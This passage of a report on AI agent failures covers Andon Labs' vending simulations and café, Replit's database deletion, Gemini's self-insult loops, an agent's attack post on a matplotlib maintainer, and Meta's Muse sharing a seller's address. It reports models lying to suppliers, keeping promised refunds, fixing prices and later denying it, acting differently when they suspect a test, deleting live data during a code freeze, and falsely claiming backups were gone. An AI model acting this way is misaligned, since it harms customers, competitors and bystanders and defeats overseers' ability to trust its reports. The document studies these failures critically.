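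Coverage was similarly split over Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona running on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cites Associated Press figures from May showing that the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup costs. Mona had bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, repeats the story that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and that the baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. According to Landymore's headline, the AI was driving the café out of business, but three days later PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By November, the evidence favored the negative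 coverage. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that the cost of running the model often equaled or exceeded the day's revenue. The entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), is also inconsistent, since it reports that no direct harm has occurred but cites violations of labor rights to justify the entry.

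### Publicity as a purpose

Andon Labs defends the shop much as it defended its vending machines, as a way of finding problems while they are still small. Co-founder Axel Backlund told Bloomberg that the firm was doing this early, scheduling mistakes included, "to show the world what will soon be possible". He thinks large companies will hand over as much as they can to AI, perhaps leaving a few executives above agents that manage everyone else. Petersson wants to start a discussion about whether society wants this. After the dismissal, he said Luna had not shown that an AI boss would be more ruthless than a human one. He also warned that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people might not want a future where such models can fire them.

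On this view, somebody will soon put agents in charge of workers, and it is better if the first company to do so guarantees wages, keeps humans in the process and publishes what goes wrong. Andon Labs' disclosures give the argument some support. The company reported the nudge and the forgotten handbook, which both undermine the claim that an AI boss acted by itself. A firm interested only in selling AI managers would have had little reason to mention either.

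Barmann, writing for SFist, sees "no clear purpose" for the shop except as a marketing tool for the startup, and admits to helping by writing about it. This view also has support. The shop's home page advertises its appearance on the front page of *The New York Times* and lists coverage by three other outlets. Luna sent pitches to the press and gave a free sweatshirt to a customer who offered to make a YouTube video. Andon Labs earns money by testing models for AI companies, and has committed about $370,000 over three years to the shop's rent and Luna's budget. Even if the shop never makes a profit, the firm gets research and attention for that money.

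The defense and the objection are compatible, because a company has to reach the public to warn it. They conflict over what Andon Labs should do when a more accurate account would attract less attention. A firm that mainly wanted to inform people would have mentioned the nudge in the same sentence as the historic first. It would probably also have told applicants that an AI was interviewing them, since people can hardly discuss whether they want an AI boss if they don't know they are talking to one.

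One can also question whether the research needed a real employee. The replays with other models show that Andon Labs can study dismissals on a computer, without risking anyone's job. But the replays could start from this scenario only because it had happened in the shop. A researcher designing a test for overly harsh AI managers might not have thought to include a manager that loses the handbook, or an employee who notices that the manager isn't really watching.

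## The simulated vending business, from panic to price-fixing

Since early 2025, Andon Labs has put more than sixty models in charge of a simulated vending machine. It can restart the simulation from scratch for each new model, which it can't do with its boutique. The early models panicked over late deliveries, and some of the later ones organized price-fixing. The job stayed roughly the same while the models improved, so the results are evidence about whether the early stories were funny because the agents were harmless or because they were bad at business.

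### How the simulation works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which the agent started with $500 and a machine with twelve slots, and paid a fee of $2 a day. It could search the web, send email, keep notes and check its balance. A second agent did the physical chores, such as stocking the machine and collecting the cash, but the first agent had to tell it in words what to do. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

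The agent looked up real wholesalers and emailed them, but the messages never left the simulation. If the address existed, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the wholesaler's reply, using facts about the real company.

A formula determined how much customers bought. GPT-4o gave each product a reference price, a usual number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall when the price rises. In an invented example, a drink costs the agent $1 and normally sells ten bottles a day at $2, and each 1 percent increase in price cuts sales by 1.5 percent. At $2.40, a 20 percent increase, sales fall by 30 percent to seven bottles, and daily profit falls from $10 to $9.80. The simulation also adjusted sales for weekday, season, weather and product variety, and added random noise.

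The score was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

### Panic over a $2 fee

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task made $844. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also produced the test's most famous breakdown.

In its shortest run, Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and failed to stock the machine. It also misread the rules and treated ten days without sales as the end of the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team, and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it addressed an email to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "automated cyber financial crime".

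The simulation automatically prompted the agent to continue its mission. Sonnet refused, writing, "The business is dead, and this is now solely a law enforcement matter." It later said that the business was physically nonexistent and that its quantum state had collapsed. By its own count, the criminals had taken $24 and it still had $476. The prompts continued for about 600 more messages, and Sonnet's last reply was blank.

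CBS News put the FBI in the headline of its web article about Logan Graham's *60 Minutes* interview, and Latent Space retold the story in the notes to its podcast with the two founders. The agent sounds like an overzealous citizen in a short retelling, but Backlund and Petersson attribute its behavior to a timing mistake. Suppliers confirmed each order with an expected delivery date, and agents often tried to restock on the morning of that date, although the goods arrived later in the day. When restocking failed, the agent looked for a bigger problem instead of checking again in the afternoon, as a person would have. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made the mistake of restocking too early.

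The founders also tested whether the agents broke down because their memory was full. The day a model's memory filled up barely correlated with the day it stopped selling (0.167), and giving GPT-4o mini more memory made it do worse. This is slight evidence against the explanation Anthropic and Andon Labs later offered for the newsroom giveaways, though those involved newer models.

Backlund and Petersson called a different breakdown "most worrisome". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, decided that a supplier called Adrian Everett had taken its money and sent nothing. He had sent the goods, but Haiku had checked its inventory only once, before they arrived. It wrote to him every day, cutting the time he had to pay from 30 days to one second. It demanded $30,926.50, of which $30,500 was for the destruction of its business, and threatened "total nuclear legal intervention".

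This is the best example of an agent being funny because it is weak. Haiku made a false accusation and then threatened an innocent person for weeks, but nobody can take a one-second deadline seriously. The same persistence would be frightening in an agent that could draft and file a plausible lawsuit.

The founders considered the more serious possibility from the start. They wrote that an AI would need to be able to make money and manage resources in many dangerous scenarios, so their test also measured abilities that they hoped people would notice if AI developed them.

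### What competent models did

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the business harder to run. Each run covers a simulated year, and the agent's score is its bank balance at the end. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, some go out of business, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score.

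In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59, 46 percent more than the previous record of $5,478.16, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) summarizes Andon Labs' account of how it did so. When a customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, Opus promised a $3.50 refund, reasoned that "every dollar counts", and never sent it. In its year-end review, Opus listed refund avoidance among its successes and said the tactic had saved hundreds of dollars. It also falsely told one supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40 percent discount.

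In the Arena, the agent persuaded all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When a rival ran out of stock, the agent sold it goods at markups of up to 75 percent. Futurism adds that the agent steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied having done so several simulated months later.

Anthropic included these findings in the model's system card. Inc. quotes the verdict that Claude was "highly motivated to win" and took concerning actions more often than earlier models had. The score doesn't show this behavior. It is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard. Bonnie's $3.50 counts the same as profit on a chocolate bar, so someone had to read the agents' messages to find out where the money came from.

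Opus 4.8 behaved better in May and made less money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception seen in the model's predecessors, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. Its failures were also funny again. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It left the machine mostly empty, and when an overpriced Coke stopped selling, it defended the price as "premium positioning". It rewrote its strategy about a hundred times per run and kept separate notes called biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE.

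Honesty doesn't fully explain Opus 4.8's lost profits, because it doesn't account for the scams. The model earned more when Andon Labs had it reason less. The firm suspects that long reasoning filled the context window, so the agent had to condense its history more often and lost details each time.

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Fable 5, another new Claude model, had gone back to lying to suppliers. In five Arena runs, it was the only model that started price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to join, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap at least that wide would appear in about one in ten such experiments even if the two models were equally prone to collude, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

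Fable 5's reasoning was more striking than its cartels. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to do so. The firm speculated that the model's limits depended on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do.

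### A price floor of $2.15

Opus 5, released in July, competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the Arena. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, describes the best-known episode. Each bottle cost the agents $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and as soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

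Such a deal is fragile because each machine can earn more by undercutting the others. Suppose tourists buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three machines charge the agreed price, each sells 30 bottles and earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. If one charges a cent less, it sells all 90 and earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, and the other two earn nothing.

Opus 5's water sales did fall to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report Sol to head office, because Sol had been competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol demanded that management fine or disqualify Opus. Management answered every complaint by saying it had received the report and might or might not act on it.

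Opus 5 soon became the worst offender. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, and refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six games. It recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that it also set itself up as a wholesaler without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

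Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both results could be correct, because Anthropic measured deception in its own audits, while Andon Labs watched the model compete for money against rivals that were also cheating. A company planning to let the model negotiate with suppliers would learn more from Andon Labs' test.

### Profit and honesty

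Some of the September results contradict the idea that better models simply behave worse. The table combines figures from the leaderboard, Andon Labs' earlier posts and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The balances come from solo runs and the price-fixing findings from the Arena. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly gives Opus 5's solo average, $11,182, as its result against rivals.

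| Model | Average balance | Claims to suppliers | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied | none reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | lied | in all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | no lies seen | proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied | rejected it about thirty times |
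| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | lied | organized it |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | cited real prices | refused every invitation |

The models with the highest and lowest balances here were both honest with suppliers. Fable 5, the most willing to collude in its group, scored well below Opus 4.7 and finished last in its Arena games. Ability evidently makes some kinds of misconduct possible but not necessary, and misconduct doesn't always improve results.

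Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed deliberate invention. Opus 5.5 met that standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Haiku could hardly have managed this deception in 2025, when it failed to realize that a delivery it was looking for had already arrived.

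### Did the early models only lack the chance?

The test changed along with the models, which complicates the comparison between 2025 and 2026. The first version had no competitors to collude with and no customers asking for refunds, so the early agents, whatever their dispositions, could not have committed most of the offenses that made news later. Andon Labs could separate ability from opportunity by running the 2025 models in the 2026 Arena and checking whether they try to collude and fail, or don't try.

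A little evidence of this kind favors the older models. Andon Labs quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing to join a cartel because "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". The same model accepted forged board papers in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom and gave everything away. It may have been as well-meaning as it looked, although a model's stated reason for an action is not always the actual cause.

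Opus 4.8 also sometimes declined to collude, but for a different reason. In one example it wrote that fixing prices with a competitor was "risky and probably against the rules". An agent that declines for this reason may collude if it concludes that nobody is enforcing the rules. A test that counts only cartels would score both models' refusals the same.

### "Whatever it takes"

The models' defenders can point out that the agents did as they were told, and a human manager with the same orders might cut corners too. Claude World quotes an instruction to "Do whatever it takes" to maximize the bank balance and presents it as the entire prompt. Andon Labs publishes a longer prompt, which includes a name for the agent, an employer and an address, but the agent is still told that it will be judged only on its bank balance.

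The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-6 Astra made more money than any other model in the table without lying, and Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud. The wording may still matter a lot. Andon Labs could measure its effect by adding one sentence that requires the agent to obey the law and keep its promises. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in fees, so six runs with the sentence and six without would cost about $1,250.

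A second defense is that the models recognized the business as a simulation in which nobody would get hurt. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time", and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". According to TechFeed, Petersson answers that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. A model that mistook a real shop for a test might cheat just as readily.

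A model can also behave better than it otherwise would when it suspects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) reports giving Claude Fable 5.2 tasks with tempting shortcuts. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a line to the prompt describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls them tentative.

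Anthropic has published figures on how often its models treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

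The problem appeared in the vending simulation in November, with Fable 5.2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, says that the model remembered the paper about the test, including that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales, as Backlund and Petersson had described their simulated customers in 2025. The model suspected a setup when a supplier closed, and it took complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, because the simulation does include failing suppliers and demands for refunds.

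Anthropic's strongest public model also traded timidly, placing orders too small to get wholesale prices and haggling weakly, so it finished only twelfth. A simulated year is poor evidence of how a model would run a real shop if the model thinks it is taking an exam or playing a game, whether it trades cautiously or ruthlessly.

### Two opposite faults

Claudius gave away too much, and Opus 4.6 kept $3.50 that it had promised to someone. Better business skills would not necessarily have turned Claudius's fault into Opus 4.6's. Anthropic blamed Claudius's generosity on its training as a helpful assistant. After Opus 4.6, Andon Labs asked what happens as developers move from that training to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving goals, in a passage quoted by Claude World. The change in training is a plausible but unproven explanation for the different faults, since the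 models differ in many other ways.

If it is right, the comic stories of 2025 were poor preparation for the models that followed. Business owners who had read about the tungsten cubes would have limited discounts, but few would have thought to check whether customers were getting their refunds. The two faults can also occur in the same model. Opus 4.8 sent thousands of dollars to swindlers and threatened its competitors with a price war if they broke the cartel.

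### From bungler to rogue

Press coverage became more worried as the models improved, but it was still funny. Manthorpe (2026) wrote in the headline of *Claude Opus 4.6*, a Sky News report, that "we may want to be worried" about how the model had passed the vending machine test. In the version Radio Royal carried, Manthorpe also wrote that the office shop had "ended in hilarious failure". TechRepublic warned companies about agents with hard targets and no good way to escalate a problem.

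Others made the ruthlessness itself entertaining. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* called Opus 4.6 "a very ruthless, but successful, capitalist". TechCrunch promoted its July article by calling Opus 5 "the best AI capitalist ever". LampLighter (2026) reposted that line on the discussion site Drudge Retort, in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*. In the Ukrainian version, Sol turns into a "Karen" when it complains to management, and Opus does not stay gullible for long.

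These few articles are enough to show that an agent doesn't have to be inept to be funny. Readers had laughed at Claudius for failing, and could now enjoy Opus 5 as a charming crook. In both kinds of story, almost nothing was at stake. Nobody would find the one-cent betrayal funny if the three agents had been setting the price of insulin. The joke about the crook may be the more misleading of the two, because it makes misconduct look like a sign of quality in a product that businesses are thinking of buying.

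Comic failures have also returned in a harder task. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. In early results, Santa Picked Up has made four sales and lost $177, Tacky & Bright has lost $95 without selling anything, and Same Day Funeral Programs has found two customers and lost $503.

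## Agent failures that reached customers and bystanders

Andon Labs announces its own agents' losses. Companies that sell agents to the public have much less control over such stories. A customer posts a screenshot, strangers share it, and the company has to respond to someone else's account of its product.

### Gemini's self-criticism

In the summer of 2025, a Reddit user asked Google's Gemini model to fix a coding bug. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* reports that Gemini failed repeatedly, called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and "all possible and impossible universes", and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Other Reddit users reported similar behavior.

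Gemini probably kept repeating itself because of how language models generate text. A model writes a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the model's own words. Once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, the most likely continuation is often the same sentence again. This doesn't explain why Gemini started insulting itself. It may have learned that tone from programmers, who complain online about their own bugs.

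An earlier case was more harmful. In June, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a failure*, a user on X posted a screenshot in which Gemini called itself a fool that "can no longer be trusted". Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. A loop that repeats a sentence doesn't explain why Gemini deleted files.

On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on Google's AI Studio, replied to a post on X about the Reddit case. He called it an "annoying infinite looping bug" that Google was working to fix, and added, "Gemini is not having that bad of a day : )". Google DeepMind told Ars Technica, more soberly, that it had made interim updates and was working on a permanent solution, according to Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders*. Google did not respond to Business Insider, whose report is in the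 AI Incident Database.

Kilpatrick's joke worked well as publicity. Reporters quoted it, and Engadget's headline used his word, "bug". The joke also reminded people that they didn't need to feel sorry for Gemini, when some users were suggesting positive reinforcement to get it working again. But he didn't explain the cause or mention the deleted files, and PC Gamer noted that he hadn't followed up. A programmer deciding whether to let Gemini work on a project unsupervised would have learned more from the spokesperson. The coverage doesn't show whether readers trusted Google more or less afterward.

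### The Replit agent and the live database

On July 18, 2025, about three weeks before Kilpatrick's joke, Jason Lemkin announced on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted his company's database. Replit sells software that lets people build apps by describing what they want. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies, which was a Replit customer.

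SaaStr later gave its own account in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. After nine days of work on the app, the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent "panicked" and issued destructive commands. It could reach the live data because Replit used the same database for testing and for real customers, which SaaStr admitted it had never suspected.

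Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on July 20 that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database, and wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". SaaStr is the only source for the number of records and the eleven warnings, although Masad did write that he had heard "the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear", as quoted in Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure*.

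The agent's messages afterward made the story famous. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* describes screenshots in which the agent admitted to a "catastrophic failure of judgment". SaaStr had been building the app for nine days, but Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent also said it had "destroyed months of work" and, when asked, rated the disaster 95 out of 100.

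The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. He soon found that he could. "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. A rollback returns a project to an earlier saved state. Fortune reported instead that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

SaaStr's article suggests that the agent claimed to have destroyed all the backups because it had no access to Replit's documentation on them and made up an answer. This explains the message better than SaaStr's description of the agent's behavior as an attempt at concealment. That description may be right about other messages, but an agent that wanted to hide its mistake would hardly claim to have destroyed the backups too. SaaStr says the false claim "nearly prevented data recovery". A customer who believed it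 might have rebuilt everything from scratch while Replit still had a good copy.

Some observers blamed the customer. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* blames Lemkin in its headline and calls the affair "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup", partly because he believed what the agent told him about rollbacks. Replit's help page *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* states that its automatic snapshots include connected databases, so a customer who reads it today can quickly see that the agent was wrong. But people buy a coding agent to avoid reading the manual, and it is reasonable to expect a company's agent to describe the company's product accurately.

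Masad offered a refund and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV, and did not joke about the failure. Within 72 hours of the problems, according to SaaStr, he had announced automatic separation of test and live databases, easier restoration, a planning-only mode for the agent, and agent access to Replit's documentation. That documentation now describes test and live databases as running on different infrastructure.

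Separating the databases was the most valuable fix, because an agent with no access to the live data can't delete it, even if it ignores its instructions. A code freeze written in a prompt is only more text for the model to process, and repeating it eleven times doesn't enforce it. SaaStr pointed out that customers still had no way to enforce a real freeze. Even so, it gave Replit "kudos (mostly)" and called the deletion "a bit of a crazy story", with a winking emoji.

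### An insulted maintainer

In February 2026, an agent caused trouble for Scott Shambaugh, who had never chosen to use it. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to the library. Willison (2026) writes that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that the account seemed to be running on OpenClaw, software for operating a personal agent. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, Shambaugh rejected the proposal because the task was only open to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him for prejudice.

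The programmer who writes jmason.ie (2026) at first found it funny that an agent had posted a complaint of discrimination over a closed code request. Then he read Shambaugh's account. Shambaugh expected that a person who found the post would be confused but would ask him about it or look up the original exchange. He worried more that another agent, such as one screening job applicants, might find the post and report its accusations without checking them.

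A second AI error followed when Ars Technica covered the dispute and attributed several sentences to Shambaugh that he had never said or written, including a warning that false content can become "part of a persistent public record". In his follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had invented some because his site blocks AI agents. Ars Technica then admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

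The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, objected to how *The Wall Street Journal* later reported the attack. It saw the article as part of a public relations campaign by Anthropic, whose chief executive warns about autonomous AI, and argued that such autonomy tends to disappear once someone discloses how humans set up the system. Some of its suspicions were misplaced. It asked whether Shambaugh was part of a laboratory experiment and whether anyone could see the blog post, but matplotlib is a real project and the agent had posted the link publicly. It also asked whether a human had told the agent to react angrily to rejection, which is a good question. The answer makes little difference to Shambaugh, who was named in the post either way, but it affects who should be held responsible.

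### A keyboard buyer and 72 eggs

Meta released Muse, an agent that can handle messages and shopping, in September 2026. Later that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, let it manage his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. He says in Sataua (2026), *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, that he went into it "like a guinea pig". Muse agreed to a lowball price, according to Constantin (2026), *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. It gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, but Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit.

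It is unclear how far Muse exceeded its permissions. *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) reports that Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. Robb says Muse never asked whether it could share the address or arrange a visit. David Singleton of Meta's AI division said he was looking into it and that, in earlier reports of this kind, Meta had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) rightly noted that this did not resolve Robb's case. By mid-October, Meta had talked to Robb about what went wrong, and he had made peace with the buyer.

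Meta had given Muse a likeable cartoon mascot, Jolly, before anything went wrong, but the mascot didn't protect the company. In *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*, Bode (2026) used Jolly to make Muse look sinister, writing that mass surveillance "has never been more adorable". This is only one critic's reaction, but it suggests that a cute character can make a harmful failure look worse. In November, Montana's attorney general was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse over reports that it had profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

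In a much milder case the same month, Matt Smith, who works for an investment firm, announced on X that a hallucination had caused 72 eggs to arrive at his house. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his exchange with the agent, which had put four cartons of 18 in his online shopping cart. Asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent wrote, "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me."

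The agent's first explanation may be a bigger problem than the eggs. It had found no note of its reasons, so it offered a plausible one, and dropped it only because Smith knew what was on his list. Someone investigating a wrong payment might not have the original to check the explanation against. Smith also seems to have missed the mistake when he approved the order, since the agent referred to "the cart you checked out".

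### Comic faults and harmful counterparts

Several of these incidents resemble things Claudius did in the office shop or the *Journal*'s newsroom. The resemblance is useful as a warning only if the same mechanism produced both the incident and Claudius's behavior.

| Fault | Comic case | Harmful counterpart | Same mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | Claudius directs payments to a Venmo account that doesn't exist | A chatbot invents quotations, and Ars Technica prints them | Probably. Plausible text fills a gap in what the model knows |
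| Mistaken authority | Claudius accepts forged board papers | Muse gives out Robb's address | No. Nobody deceived Muse about who was in charge |
| False report of work done | Claudius says it left cash beside the machine | Replit's agent says it destroyed every version of the database | Probably. Each describes an action that never happened |
| Eagerness to please | Claudius gives discounts to people who ask | Muse accepts a low offer and shares the address on request | Possibly. Robb's settings may explain part of it |
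| Claim to be present | Claudius says it is standing at the vending machine | Muse tells the waiting buyer "Yep, I'm here!" | Only partly. Muse was writing on Robb's behalf |

With both the forged papers and the shared address, an agent did something its owner would have forbidden, but the two failures need different remedies. Checking documents against a trusted record would have stopped the newsroom coup but would not have helped Robb, whose address and permission to reply were both genuine. According to Arntz, an agent may treat permission to answer messages as permission to share sensitive information. The remedy for that is to require separate approval for each kind of action.

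The most striking similarity is that Claudius and Muse both claimed to be present, in nearly the same words. Claudius did so during its identity crisis, but Muse could produce its message without any confusion about its identity. It was answering as Robb, a buyer had asked or implied that he should be there, and sellers usually write "Yep, I'm here!" in reply. Neither agent could verify its claim. Fixing Claudius's identity crisis would not necessarily have prevented Muse's message.

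Eagerness to please is the hardest to judge, because the agent may have been following instructions. Robb complained that Muse gave his address "when the guy asked", much as Claudius gave discount codes to customers who asked for them. But a seller who wants to get rid of a keyboard might well tell an agent to accept any reasonable offer and give buyers the address. Meta could settle this by publishing, with Robb's consent, the instructions and permissions Muse had at the time.

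### What people do when they laugh

Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, tries to explain why failures like these are so popular. Sarkar, who studies how people use computers, takes his examples from chatbot answers in 2024, such as advice to put glue on pizza or eat one small rock a day. He argues that people who ask how many rocks to eat already know the answer and want something to show other people. A sensible reply would disappoint them, so in his view the stupid answer is the correct one in that setting. Google said that practically nobody had asked the question about rocks before the screenshots went viral, which supports his argument.

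The joke also needs a victim, and according to Sarkar, everyone who shares the answer imagines a naive user who might believe it and enjoys not being that person. He suspects that they partly see themselves in this user and laugh to distance themselves. Laughing together also reassures them that they are safe and in control. It can also be pleasant simply because the embarrassing mistake was made by a computer and not a person.

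Sarkar doesn't think the public should stop joking about AI's mistakes. He doubts that the jokes distract people much from serious questions about AI, though he notes that they can be used to brush those questions aside, as when someone asks how AI could take your job if it can't spell "strawberry". He objects to researchers using stupid answers to illustrate AI's failures, because he thinks these examples take up space that real harms could have filled and make the harms listed beside them look frivolous. His essay is theoretical and he didn't measure how audiences react, so the claim about frivolity remains a hypothesis.

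His account fits Claudius very well. Anthropic's employees didn't need tungsten cubes, and the *Journal*'s reporters didn't need a betta fish. They asked for these things to see what would happen, and a polite refusal would have spoiled the fun. Asking Replit's agent to score its own catastrophe was similar, because the score couldn't help anyone recover the data. Tom's Hardware called the result humorous "for us outside viewers".

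The account works less well for the rest of the Replit story, because Lemkin was trying to build an app and needed the agent to obey. In Robb's case the naive user was a real buyer, who believed the message, made the trip, and waited outside a building at night. Sarkar's readers can laugh at the thought of someone eating a rock because they don't know of anyone who has done it. Agents turn foolish sentences into actions, and those actions may affect people who don't know about the joke.

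### When a failure can be a joke

Whether an agent failure can be told as a comic story depends most on who gets hurt. The failure gets harder to joke about as the harm moves further from the person who chose to use the agent. Smith paid for his own eggs, so he could joke about the order without making fun of anyone else's loss. Lemkin lost his company's records, which were also records about other people. Shambaugh was a volunteer who had no contract with anyone, no settings to adjust and no refund to ask for.

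It also matters who, if anyone, can undo the damage. Lemkin's experience became "a bit of a crazy story" only because Replit had backups. Robb told Muse to ask before arranging another pickup, but the buyer still knew Robb's address. Shambaugh couldn't take down a post on someone else's blog. Even a reversible failure can become permanent if the only person able to reverse it believes an agent's false claim that it can't be reversed.

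It also matters who jokes about a failure first. Smith and Lemkin could joke about their own losses, and others could join in afterward. If Masad had opened with a smiley face while a customer's data was missing, he would have seemed to be laughing at the customer. Kilpatrick could use one because the post he was answering showed a model insulting itself, not a user who had lost work. A smiley face would have been a poor reply to the person whose files Gemini deleted in June.

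Anthropic's first shop met all of these conditions from the start, and Robb's sale could have met them by luck. If Robb had been at home that night, Muse would have sent the same messages, but he might have sold a keyboard for less than he wanted and posted a cheerful story about how easily his assistant gave in.

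## What experiments show about admitting mistakes and joking about them

Sarkar only guessed that stupid answers make the harms listed beside them look frivolous. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested similar ideas in experiments with clumsy students, faulty robots, joking brands and, more recently, chatbots that apologize. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measured different things.

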